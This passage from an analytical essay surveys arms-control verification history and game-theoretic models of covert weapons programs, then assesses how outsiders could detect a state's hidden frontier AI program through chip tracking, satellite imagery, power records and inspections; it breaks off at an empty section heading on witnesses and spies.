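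Libya's exposure was also somewhat lucky. The political scientist Alex Bollfrass reports in Good Authority, an online political science magazine, that intelligence agencies typically assess programs that rely heavily on imports less accurately than others. British and American agencies underestimated Pakistan's progress even though they had watched Khan while he was still buying for Pakistan.

### Iklé's question: after detection, what?

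In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked in *Foreign Affairs* what should happen after someone detects a violation. He thought diplomats were so preoccupied with detecting secret nuclear tests that they were neglecting how to respond. Iklé had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears the consequences will outweigh its gains. A government that expects detection may still cheat if it thinks it can, in his words, "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

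*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains why Iklé was pessimistic about the response to a detected violation. He thought the injured country might not want to endanger larger policies over it, that people around the world would soon forget it, and that the violator could exploit the weaknesses of international organizations. He saw some use for economic and political sanctions but thought they were unlikely to work without military measures.

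Iklé divided military responses to a violation into two kinds. Restorative measures return the military balance to what it would have been without the treaty. The United States did something like this in 2019, when it left a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of testing one. Restorative measures are a weak deterrent. Iklé summed up the cheat's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a cheat who escapes detection gains and one who is caught is no worse off than if there had been no treaty.

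Punitive measures, such as a military build-up by the injured side, go further and leave the violator worse off than before. They deter better, but the injured side must be visibly ready to pay for the build-up and risk an arms race. A government that signed the treaty to avoid that expense and risk may not be convincing when it threatens a build-up.

The record since 1961 mostly supports Iklé, as does Germany's earlier record. The Allies withdrew their inspectors from Germany to improve relations, Western governments protested to Gorbachev only in private, and Syria lost only its voting rights at the OPCW. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end an international investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

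Exposure led to enforcement when the enforcing government had something the violator badly needed and was willing to withhold it. Taiwan depended on American arms and protection. Libya wanted to trade with the West again, and Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions. American officials said they could not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk stood. In Iran, exposure seems to have stopped only the most direct weapons work.

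North Korea is the clearest example of why early detection may not be enough. Soon after it accepted safeguards in 1992, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The diplomacy that followed looked fairly successful in 2001, when Roberts cited the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, who credited sanctions with swaying the North Korean leadership. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

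Roberts thought that much had improved since 1961. Many treaties now had their own bodies for handling violations, and the Security Council had become the final authority for several of them. But he also saw that when a treaty has many members, most of them have little to fear from any one violator. Iklé had not needed to consider this problem because he wrote mostly about two superpowers. East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's cheating, and Middle Eastern governments took little in North Korea's. Member governments could also find it more convenient to dispute the American evidence than to act on it, and the mistaken "yellow rain" accusation had given them grounds for doubt.

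US officials were still debating what to do about violations in October 1983, a few months after they discovered the radar. In a White House memorandum titled *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?*, Clark (1983) sent President Reagan a senator's article on what Soviet cheating implied.

Governments also watch what happens to those that give up their weapons programs. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, whom the rebels killed. That spring, before he fell, North Korea's foreign ministry said that disarming had left Libya open to attack. Since then, it has probably been harder to persuade governments that they will be safe if they disarm.

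### What the known cases leave out

The table contains only discovered programs, which may distort the durations as well as the number. The 11-year figure may be too long, because a government that gave up secret work after two years would probably not appear in the table, or too short, because a program still secret after 30 years would not appear either. And if exposure usually takes about a decade, most covert programs that began after 2016 would not have been exposed yet.

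Compliance is even harder to study. The IAEA spends years checking that a country has no secret nuclear work, and often it cannot finish. Baker reports that for 2021 it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both ordinary safeguards and the Additional Protocol. Hardly any of them are likely to have a hidden program. Verification is meant to deter governments from starting one, but a government that considered a program and dropped it for fear of the inspectors would look the same as one that never considered it.

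Baker finds no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret enrichment or plutonium plant while the Additional Protocol was in effect there. The protocol may have deterred states from trying. But it is optional, and a state planning such a plant has a reason not to sign, so its good record is probably due in part to the states that joined being less likely to try.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, an article in *International Security*, covers nearly every country from 1954 to 2000. In any given year, a country with a nuclear power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons program, compared with 0.20 percent for a country without one. The difference largely disappears after adjusting for wealth and industry. Multiplying these rates by the number of country-years in each group gives about 15 starts in 47 years.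 Many of those countries had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so this figure is a better measure of interest in the bomb than of cheating on the treaty.

Baker cites a count of seven states that cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty by seeking nuclear weapons while belonging to it as non-nuclear members: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. That is about 4 percent of the roughly 185 states that have promised not to acquire them. The list leaves out Taiwan, perhaps because most governments do not recognize it as a state. With so few cases, including or excluding one changes the rate noticeably.

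In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) estimate a yearly rate from four secret efforts uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Four discoveries in 34 years is about 0.12 a year. Without Iraq and North Korea, whose programs began before 1991, the rate falls to 0.06. Their list omits Libya, and adding it to the four would raise the rate to about 0.15.

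These are rates of discovery, so states must start secret programs at least this often. If outsiders eventually find 90 percent of such programs, four discoveries imply between four and five programs. If they find half, there were about eight, and if they find a quarter, about 16. Allison and Herzog favor a figure near 90 percent, but they take it from the IAEA's target for detecting the diversion of nuclear material. The agency's record of finding undeclared sites was much worse, at least before the Additional Protocol.

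### How often intelligence agencies were wrong

Judging by their own governments' records, intelligence agencies did fairly well. Bollfrass compared Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programs with what historians later learned and found that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, and continental European estimates about half the time. He argues that the public thinks less of the agencies because inquiries examine failures and seldom routine successes. Intelligence was better where IAEA inspections were more demanding, even when inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites. Larger programs were harder to assess. The Soviet biological program fits this pattern, since employing tens of thousands of people did not expose it.

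Miller (2021) studied a narrower question, whether American analysts could tell which countries wanted nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent of nearly 200 testable judgments from 1957 to 1966 were correct. In 1957 and 1958 the analysts were right only about half the time, because they wrongly expected countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany to seek the bomb. They improved greatly from 1960, which Miller attributes to learning from the early mistakes. Even in the better years, about 13 of 105 judgments that a country was not seeking nuclear weapons, or would not seek them, proved wrong.

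Researchers disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. Bollfrass found that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common, while *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American estimates, describes errors in both directions. Researchers probably disagree partly because they measure different things. The early false alarms Miller describes were about who would want a bomb, while the underestimates Bollfrass found were about how far a program had got. An agency could easily overestimate how many countries will start a program and also underestimate how far existing programs have got.

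Intelligence assessments can be rated accurate even when they missed a secret facility. In 1978 Argentina, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, began building a secret uranium enrichment plant that only about a dozen people knew about in full. Bollfrass's later study, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, rates British and American judgments of Argentina's intentions as largely accurate, because Argentina probably never meant to build a bomb. But British analysts were unaware of the plant, and the American assessments did not mention it until after Argentina's president announced it in 1983. The CIA claimed in 1985 that it had known since 1981. A former Argentine official says his colleagues gave the American embassy's nuclear attaché a tour with everything camouflaged.

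The scores also depend on which programs are known. If a country has a program that nobody has found, every past estimate that it had none counts as correct. The true figure may therefore be lower than Bollfrass's 90 percent, though perhaps not by much. Baker gives two reasons to expect few undiscovered nuclear programs. A government that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it eventually, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them.

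Both reasons apply less well to other weapons. The Soviet Union gained no prestige from its anthrax and, as far as anyone has established, never tried to deter anyone with it. Its biological program needed no rare material that inspectors could count. The share of treaty members that have secretly worked on biological weapons could be well above the nuclear figure of 4 percent, but no comparable data exist to check this.

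## When a state hides a program instead of stopping it

Past discovery rates suggest how often governments get caught running covert programs, but not how a government that knew the odds would respond to a limit on AI or a rival's stabilization plan. It could comply, race openly or race in secret. The model below illustrates that choice with invented numbers, because nobody has measured what any government would gain or lose.

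### A model of the choice

Let complying be worth c to the state and racing openly be worth o. Hiding is a gamble. If outsiders have a chance q of detecting the program in any one year, and the state needs T years to finish, its chance of finishing undetected is

s = (1 − q)^T

A state that finishes gets the prize V, and one that gets caught loses the prize and pays a penalty D. Either way it pays k for tunnels, front companies and slower work. Hiding is therefore worth

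sV − (1 − s)D − k

Suppose that V = 100, D = 50, k = 10, T = 5, c = 20 and o = 30. If q is 0.1, the state has a 59 percent chance of finishing, and hiding is worth about 29. This is slightly less than o, so the state races openly. Its rival then threatens to sabotage or bomb any project it can see, which cuts o to 5 but doesn't change the value of hiding.

| Situation | q | Comply | Race openly | Hide | Choice |
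|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 29 | Race openly |
| Threat against visible projects | 0.1 | 20 | 5 | 29 | Hide |
| Same threat, better detection | 0.2 | 20 | 5 | −11 | Comply |
| Same, but complying looks like surrender | 0.2 | −20 | 5 | −11 | Race openly |
| Same, with a harsher threat | 0.2 | −20 | −15 | −11 | Hide |
| Original threat, better terms for complying | 0.1 | 40 | 5 | 29 | Comply |

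Better detection makes the threat work as intended. But if the state expects permanent subordination once it stops, c, its payoff from stopping, might fall to −20. It then goes back to racing openly, because a payoff of 5 is better than the −11 it expects from hiding. It hides only if the threat also pushes the payoff from open racing below −11, and then it does so despite a two in three chance of getting caught.

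Threatening visible projects makes a state that would race openly hide its program only if hiding was already its second choice. With the original values of c and o, this happens when the yearly chance of detection is between about 9.7 and 11.8 percent. Below that range the state hides whether or not anyone threatens it, and above it the threat makes the state comply. The range is narrow because open racing is worth only 10 points more than complying before the threat. If open racing were worth 60, the range would start at about 4.4 percent. A government planning such a threat would need to know q quite precisely to predict whether the state would hide or comply. Iraq's turn to secret work after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor resembles the second row of the table.

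The size of the penalty matters less when detection is good. At q = 0.2, with c still at 20, a penalty of about 5 would make the threatened state comply, because it also loses the prize if it is caught. At q = 0.1, the penalty would have to rise from 50 to about 71. Both figures assume that someone stops the program after finding it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper skeptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. If other governments only protest and the work continues, as Germany's did after 1926, the state still gets the prize and hiding is worth as much as 90.

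The other way to change a state's choice is to offer it better terms. If complying is worth 40 to a state, it complies at q = 0.1. It would comply even without a threat, because 40 is also more than the 30 it could get by racing openly. A share in the leader's technology or a security guarantee might be worth that much to a state that believed the offer.

### Hidden investment and preventive war

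The model takes the threat as given. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) works out when a rival would attack to stop a program. Many earlier theories traced large, rapid shifts in power to economic growth, which a government cannot easily promise to forgo. Debs and Monteiro instead assume that a government causes the shift by choosing to make a military investment, and that its rival can attack before the investment takes effect.

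If the rival can see perfectly whether the state invests in the weapon, there is no war. The state knows that investing would bring an attack, so it doesn't invest, and the rival has no reason to attack. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapon and present it as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a program exists.

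Another invented example shows how a rival could decide on such an attack. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a state has begun a secret five-year program. Attacking would do the rival 20 units of harm and would certainly end any program, while a finished program would do it 100. It should therefore attack if it puts the chance of a program above 20 percent. Suppose it has still detected nothing just before the program would be complete. If q is 0.1, five years without detection lower its estimate only to 28 percent, and it attacks. If q is 0.2, the estimate falls to 18 percent and it does not attack.

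In the first case the rival attacks even if the state never had a program. Poor detection therefore makes hiding more attractive and also makes honest compliance more dangerous, which lowers c. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which came after inspectors had found no revived nuclear program, is a clear warning to a government that has complied but cannot prove it.

### Transparency and security

More inspection would raise q, but governments so often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why, using a model in which one state may arm and the other watches. The watching state can offer a settlement or take costly action, such as war, sanctions or arming in turn. The arming state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to invest in weapons. Monitoring can miss an investment but never raises a false alarm, and it costs no money. However, what the inspectors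 learn may help the watching state in a later conflict.

Without an agreement, the arming state stays closed and invests. An agreement would save both sides the cost of arming and conflict, and the watching state can use part of that saving to reward compliance. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future payoffs, the arming state can be trusted not to cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

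Here λ is the chance that one round of secret investment produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects a round that hasn't produced it yet. S is the saving from the agreement, G is what the state would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of the round. The left side is a cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. With S = 20, G = 100, k = 2 and λ = 0.1, monitoring has to detect at least a third of unsuccessful secret rounds to deter cheating. If the technology moves twice as fast, so that λ is 0.2, the share rises to seven eighths.

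Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, above which the watching state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection satisfies both governments, even though both would prefer an agreement to an arms race. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, they could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

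The model assumes that everyone learns of a finished weapon at once, because its owner wants to bargain with it. That assumption doesn't fit the Soviet germ weapons.

Coe and Vaynman's best historical case is Iraq in the 1990s. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors who checked either would have learned how to reach him. The United States was supporting his opponents at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Drawing on Gregory Koblentz's work, Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect the regime, and they reject the common explanation that Saddam was bluffing Iran. Saddam's remarks to the FBI about Iran are evidence against this conclusion, but in recordings of his meetings, officials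 discuss the danger that inspectors' requests posed to the regime.

The treaties between the world wars limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain did not want foreigners to discover how few military supplies it had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman cite the Allied supervision of Germany as proof that inspectors could have checked armies and air forces. That gives the supervision too much credit, because Germany had flying and tank schools in the Soviet Union.

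Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities, then realized it could not accept the same inspections of its own. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead provided for closer inspection of one missile factory, where a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. An article in War on the Rocks calls this property "filterability" and argues that monitoring AI chips would require it. Records that seem harmless, such as when chips are idle, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and better AI analysis would extract more from them. But the article says nobody knows whether such filtering would work against a hostile government.

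Coe and Vaynman point out that the three arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure makes the cases important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The theory is most convincing where officials recorded their fear of what inspectors would see, as they did in London and Washington.

### Dual-use technology

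The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver them, based on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. If the technology is widely used, that access exposes more unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe hold politics and the balance of power constant to study how technology can make arms control harder, and they don't claim that it decides the outcome.

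| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no working verification. Nuclear technology is just as hard to interpret from outside, but it is isolated enough that governments can admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their armed forces.

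A technology can move between cells. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space rockets and missiles, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos that looked nothing like a space center, and the superpowers agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe give most of the credit to this change, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both probably helped, since the silos were useful evidence only if the other side could photograph them. Civilian and military space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. In the late 1970s, during failed talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one.

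AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict that it will fall into the dead zone and that efforts to control it face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian AI systems may look identical until someone examines the code, and AI will be part of so many other systems that few governments would allow such an inspection. This argument is good for software but applies less well to the large data centers that train it, which are at least visible.

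Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage. That could be tolerable for a weapon that a state might use many times. But if the first state to finish an AI program gains a lasting advantage, a rule that applies only afterward would be of little use.

### What the model leaves out

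The simple model counts every detection before the program is finished as a success, but some detections come too late for other governments to respond. If q is 0.2 and they need three years to organize a response, they must discover the program in its first two years. The chance that hiding succeeds then rises from 33 to 64 percent, and the value of hiding rises from −11 to 36.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies this problem for two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that the other doesn't answer is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1.0. A country that detects cheating in time restarts its own program, which leaves both with 1.0. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to remove the temptation to cheat, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0,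 or about 2.5, the same as restraint. Quite poor monitoring can therefore deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The time available to respond shrinks during the pause. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and would initially need 12 months of secret work to catch the paused leader. Because both countries keep adding chips, a secret program that began a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7. Monitoring that takes ten months to find a violation is therefore fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. Faster detection costs more, and after about 19 months the two countries are no longer willing to pay for it. Halving the cost extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it means they never agree. Gan chose the payoffs and costs without evidence to estimate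 them, so the finding that the response time shrinks is more reliable than any of the specific dates. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, whereas Coe and Vaynman count only the harm to security, and a real government would face both.

A threatened response to cheating also has to be believable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe, because the parties then lose more by abandoning it. But Gan finds that in a scenario where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower therefore has no reason to believe the threat to restart, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race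 more survivable.

Mutual suspicion can change a state's choice even if neither side is cheating. The model treats c, the value of complying, as fixed, but it is much lower for a state whose rival may be hiding a program. Suppose that complying is worth 20 if the rival is honest and −100 if the rival secretly wins. If the chance of a secret win is one in three, c falls to −20, the value at which the state refused to comply in the table. Inspecting both sides would help, but Coe and Vaynman report that their trade-off persists when both can arm. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models states that are unsure whether their interests conflict at all. It finds that limited containment, short of war, can reduce a rising state's incentive to fake cooperation, which makes its cooperation better evidence of its intentions.

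Governments also act on estimates of q that may be wrong. A threatened state that believes q is 0.1 when it is really 0.2 will hide its program and probably get caught. The watching side makes mistakes too. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, although some analysts pointed out that the obstruction might be meant to protect the regime. *Are You Certain?* argues that leaders often claim more precision than their information supports, especially when they leave diplomats out of the assessment, and that this false certainty can make war more likely.

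Finally, the model treats the state as one decision-maker, but the people who gain from a covert program may not be the ones who suffer if it is exposed. Soviet biologists got laboratories and careers from Biopreparat, while Gorbachev had to answer for it abroad. In the missile talks of the 1980s, the Soviet military opposed inspections until political leaders decided that the military was mostly hiding incompetence and overruled it. A change of leadership can therefore change every number in the model. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that this kind of political uncertainty can sometimes make arms control possible.

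## How a hidden AI program could be detected

Whether a threatened state hides its AI program depends heavily on q, the yearly chance that outsiders detect it. Nobody has measured q for AI, because no treaty limits frontier systems and so no inspector has had to look for a violation. Researchers have instead worked out what a secret program would need and how much of it outsiders could find.

### What a frontier program needs

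A hidden AI program would mainly need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Researchers often measure it in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 of these chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the figure nearer 150 megawatts, of which the chips themselves use only about 70. The rest goes to other parts of the servers and to the network that connects them.

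In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 megawatts, or seven times the power of such a site. A secret program with 100,000 H100s would therefore have far less compute than the leading companies. It would matter much more if a treaty were limiting those companies.

The number of chips needed to violate an agreement depends on where the agreement sets its limit. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed size. The lowest limit is 10^24 arithmetic operations and the highest is 10^27. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it averages 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, reaching the lowest limit takes about 320 chips and reaching the highest takes about 320,000. Inspectors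 would therefore have to find installations a thousand times smaller under the lowest limit than under the highest.

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a large one needs a lot of cooling equipment as well as a heavy power connection. It also needs people on site every day. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, according to figures that Teague and colleagues cite. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day. Technicians, construction workers and power company engineers would all know that something large was running there, even if few knew its purpose.

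Algorithms are the hardest part of a hidden AI program to trace. A research team's best ideas fit in a short document, and a finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, fit on a few disks. A secret program that obtained either from a rival could make more progress with the same chips, and satellite images would not reveal the gain.

### Which methods exist now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check an agreement. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. The paper treats satellite images and public records as less robust supplements.

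The methods that rely on people are closest to ready. Scher and Thiergart think governments could use physical inspections immediately, and spies and whistleblower programs within a year. Most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Who bought chips, and how many are missing | Usable now, with gaps |
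| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings with heavy cooling | Usable now for big sites |
| Electricity records | Large, constant power use | Usable now if the power company cooperates |
| Physical inspections | Whether declared chips are still in place | Usable now if the state admits inspectors |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spies | Where hidden sites are and what they do | Usable now, with uncertain results |
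| Monitoring devices attached to chips | What known chips are computing | Needs research, perhaps under two years for one design |
| Security features inside chips | A chip's location and use | Needs research and better protection against tampering |

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centers. These buildings may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one training run over several smaller sites. The chip supply chain, by contrast, depends on very few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under an agreement, inspectors could track every new chip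 from the factory to a monitored site. If that worked, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Less is known about where the chips are than about who owns them. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house only 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities.

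Government purchasing records can provide some of the missing evidence. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and concludes that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. This method works only while the buyer keeps publishing its records. Russia classified the procurement records of its military biological laboratories in 2022, and a government starting a secret AI program would presumably not advertise for chips.

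### Chips smuggled to China

The best evidence on how well sales records work comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's.

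To reach this figure, Epoch AI first used indictments and investigative journalism to add up cases of chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain. These cases total almost 300,000 H100e, and two of them account for about nine tenths. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court, so Epoch AI reduced the total somewhat. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100e.

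The second method started from the market inside China. Journalists had counted the vendors and asked some of them how much they sold. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of vendors by a plausible yearly volume and added an allowance for buyers who did not use a vendor. That gave about 700,000. The final estimate averages the results of the two methods, with more weight on the first.

The two results agree fairly well, but both ranges are very wide. The biggest unknown in the first method is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). For every 100,000 chips in known cases, the total smuggled would be 400,000 at 25 percent, 1 million at 10 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American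 Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar. But ChinaTalk started from the Center's figures, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the Center's method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

The smuggling violated American controls, not a treaty. China never agreed to those controls, and selling the chips is legal there. Vendors advertised them online, and one broker's customer made electrical appliances. Undeclared compute means AI chips or data centers left out of a declaration that an agreement requires, so the smuggled chips do not qualify. The estimate also does not show that any of them went to a secret government program.

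Epoch AI's evidence on smuggling shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can go missing even though only a few companies make them. A treaty might track chips better, because China would be helping to enforce it and inspectors could visit the buyers. But a secret government program might leave less evidence than smuggling does. Half of Epoch AI's evidence exists because smugglers had to find customers, which a government hiding its own program would not need to do.

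### Images, heat and electricity

Satellites are the obvious way to look for large data centers, which can be recognized mostly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet it fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building would be unusual. Infrared images can help show whether the equipment is running. Smaller facilities are harder to spot because they use the same kind of air conditioning as many ordinary buildings.

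Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e when nobody is trying to hide them. They rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. If a government is hiding its work, they write, nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. They add that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

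Recognizing a data center in a photograph is easier than finding one in a large country. If software wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary buildings, searching a million of them would produce 10,000 false leads. Epoch AI starts with news reports, rumors and existing databases, then uses images to check what it finds. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to turn up this way, and that the many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's cooling capacity can also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. These results come from the United States, where building permits and company filings are mostly public.

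Satellite images are very useful once somebody knows where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the companies' announcements and found that the activity on the ground did not match. The same method could test a government's claim that it had stopped building.

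Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data center's demand is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A 10-megawatt load is therefore a reason to visit a building, but it doesn't prove what is inside. The records also belong to the power company, which may answer to the government of the suspected country.

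Unusual locations could make data centers harder to find, but they have drawbacks. Teague and colleagues judged underwater data centers a comparatively unlikely choice because repairs would be so difficult and satellites could watch the construction. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* calls data centers in general "costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable" and describes Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centers in March 2026. A government that expected such attacks might well decide to conceal its data centers despite the expense.

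### Inspecting known data centers

Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data center and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. This would need no new technology, but as in Syria, it would not reveal anything the government had left off its list.

A secret program might also run inside a declared site, much as Iraqi weapons scientists worked in buildings next to the reactors that inspectors visited at Tuwaitha. Counting chips would not expose it, because the same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Scher and Thiergart describe a remedy called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check parts of it, and the operator then must show that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. At a large site, the check has to cover nearly all the work, because if inspectors could account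 for 95 percent of the work of a million chips, the rest would still equal 50,000 chips running full time.

The most direct check is to run part of a declared job again and compare the results. That requires a data center that both governments trust with their secrets, which doesn't exist yet. Another approach is to limit how much data can move between groups of chips, so that the groups can run models for users but can't easily train a large one together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. They also think one design for a secure device beside each chip could be ready in under two years and fitted to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues warn that governments will probably be able to get around the hardware methods until much more research and testing has been done.

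Until then, the most reliable option is an agreement that requires operators to switch off any chips whose work inspectors cannot verify. This would also stop legitimate work on those chips, so governments would be reluctant to accept it for more than a fraction of their chips.

### Witnesses and spies

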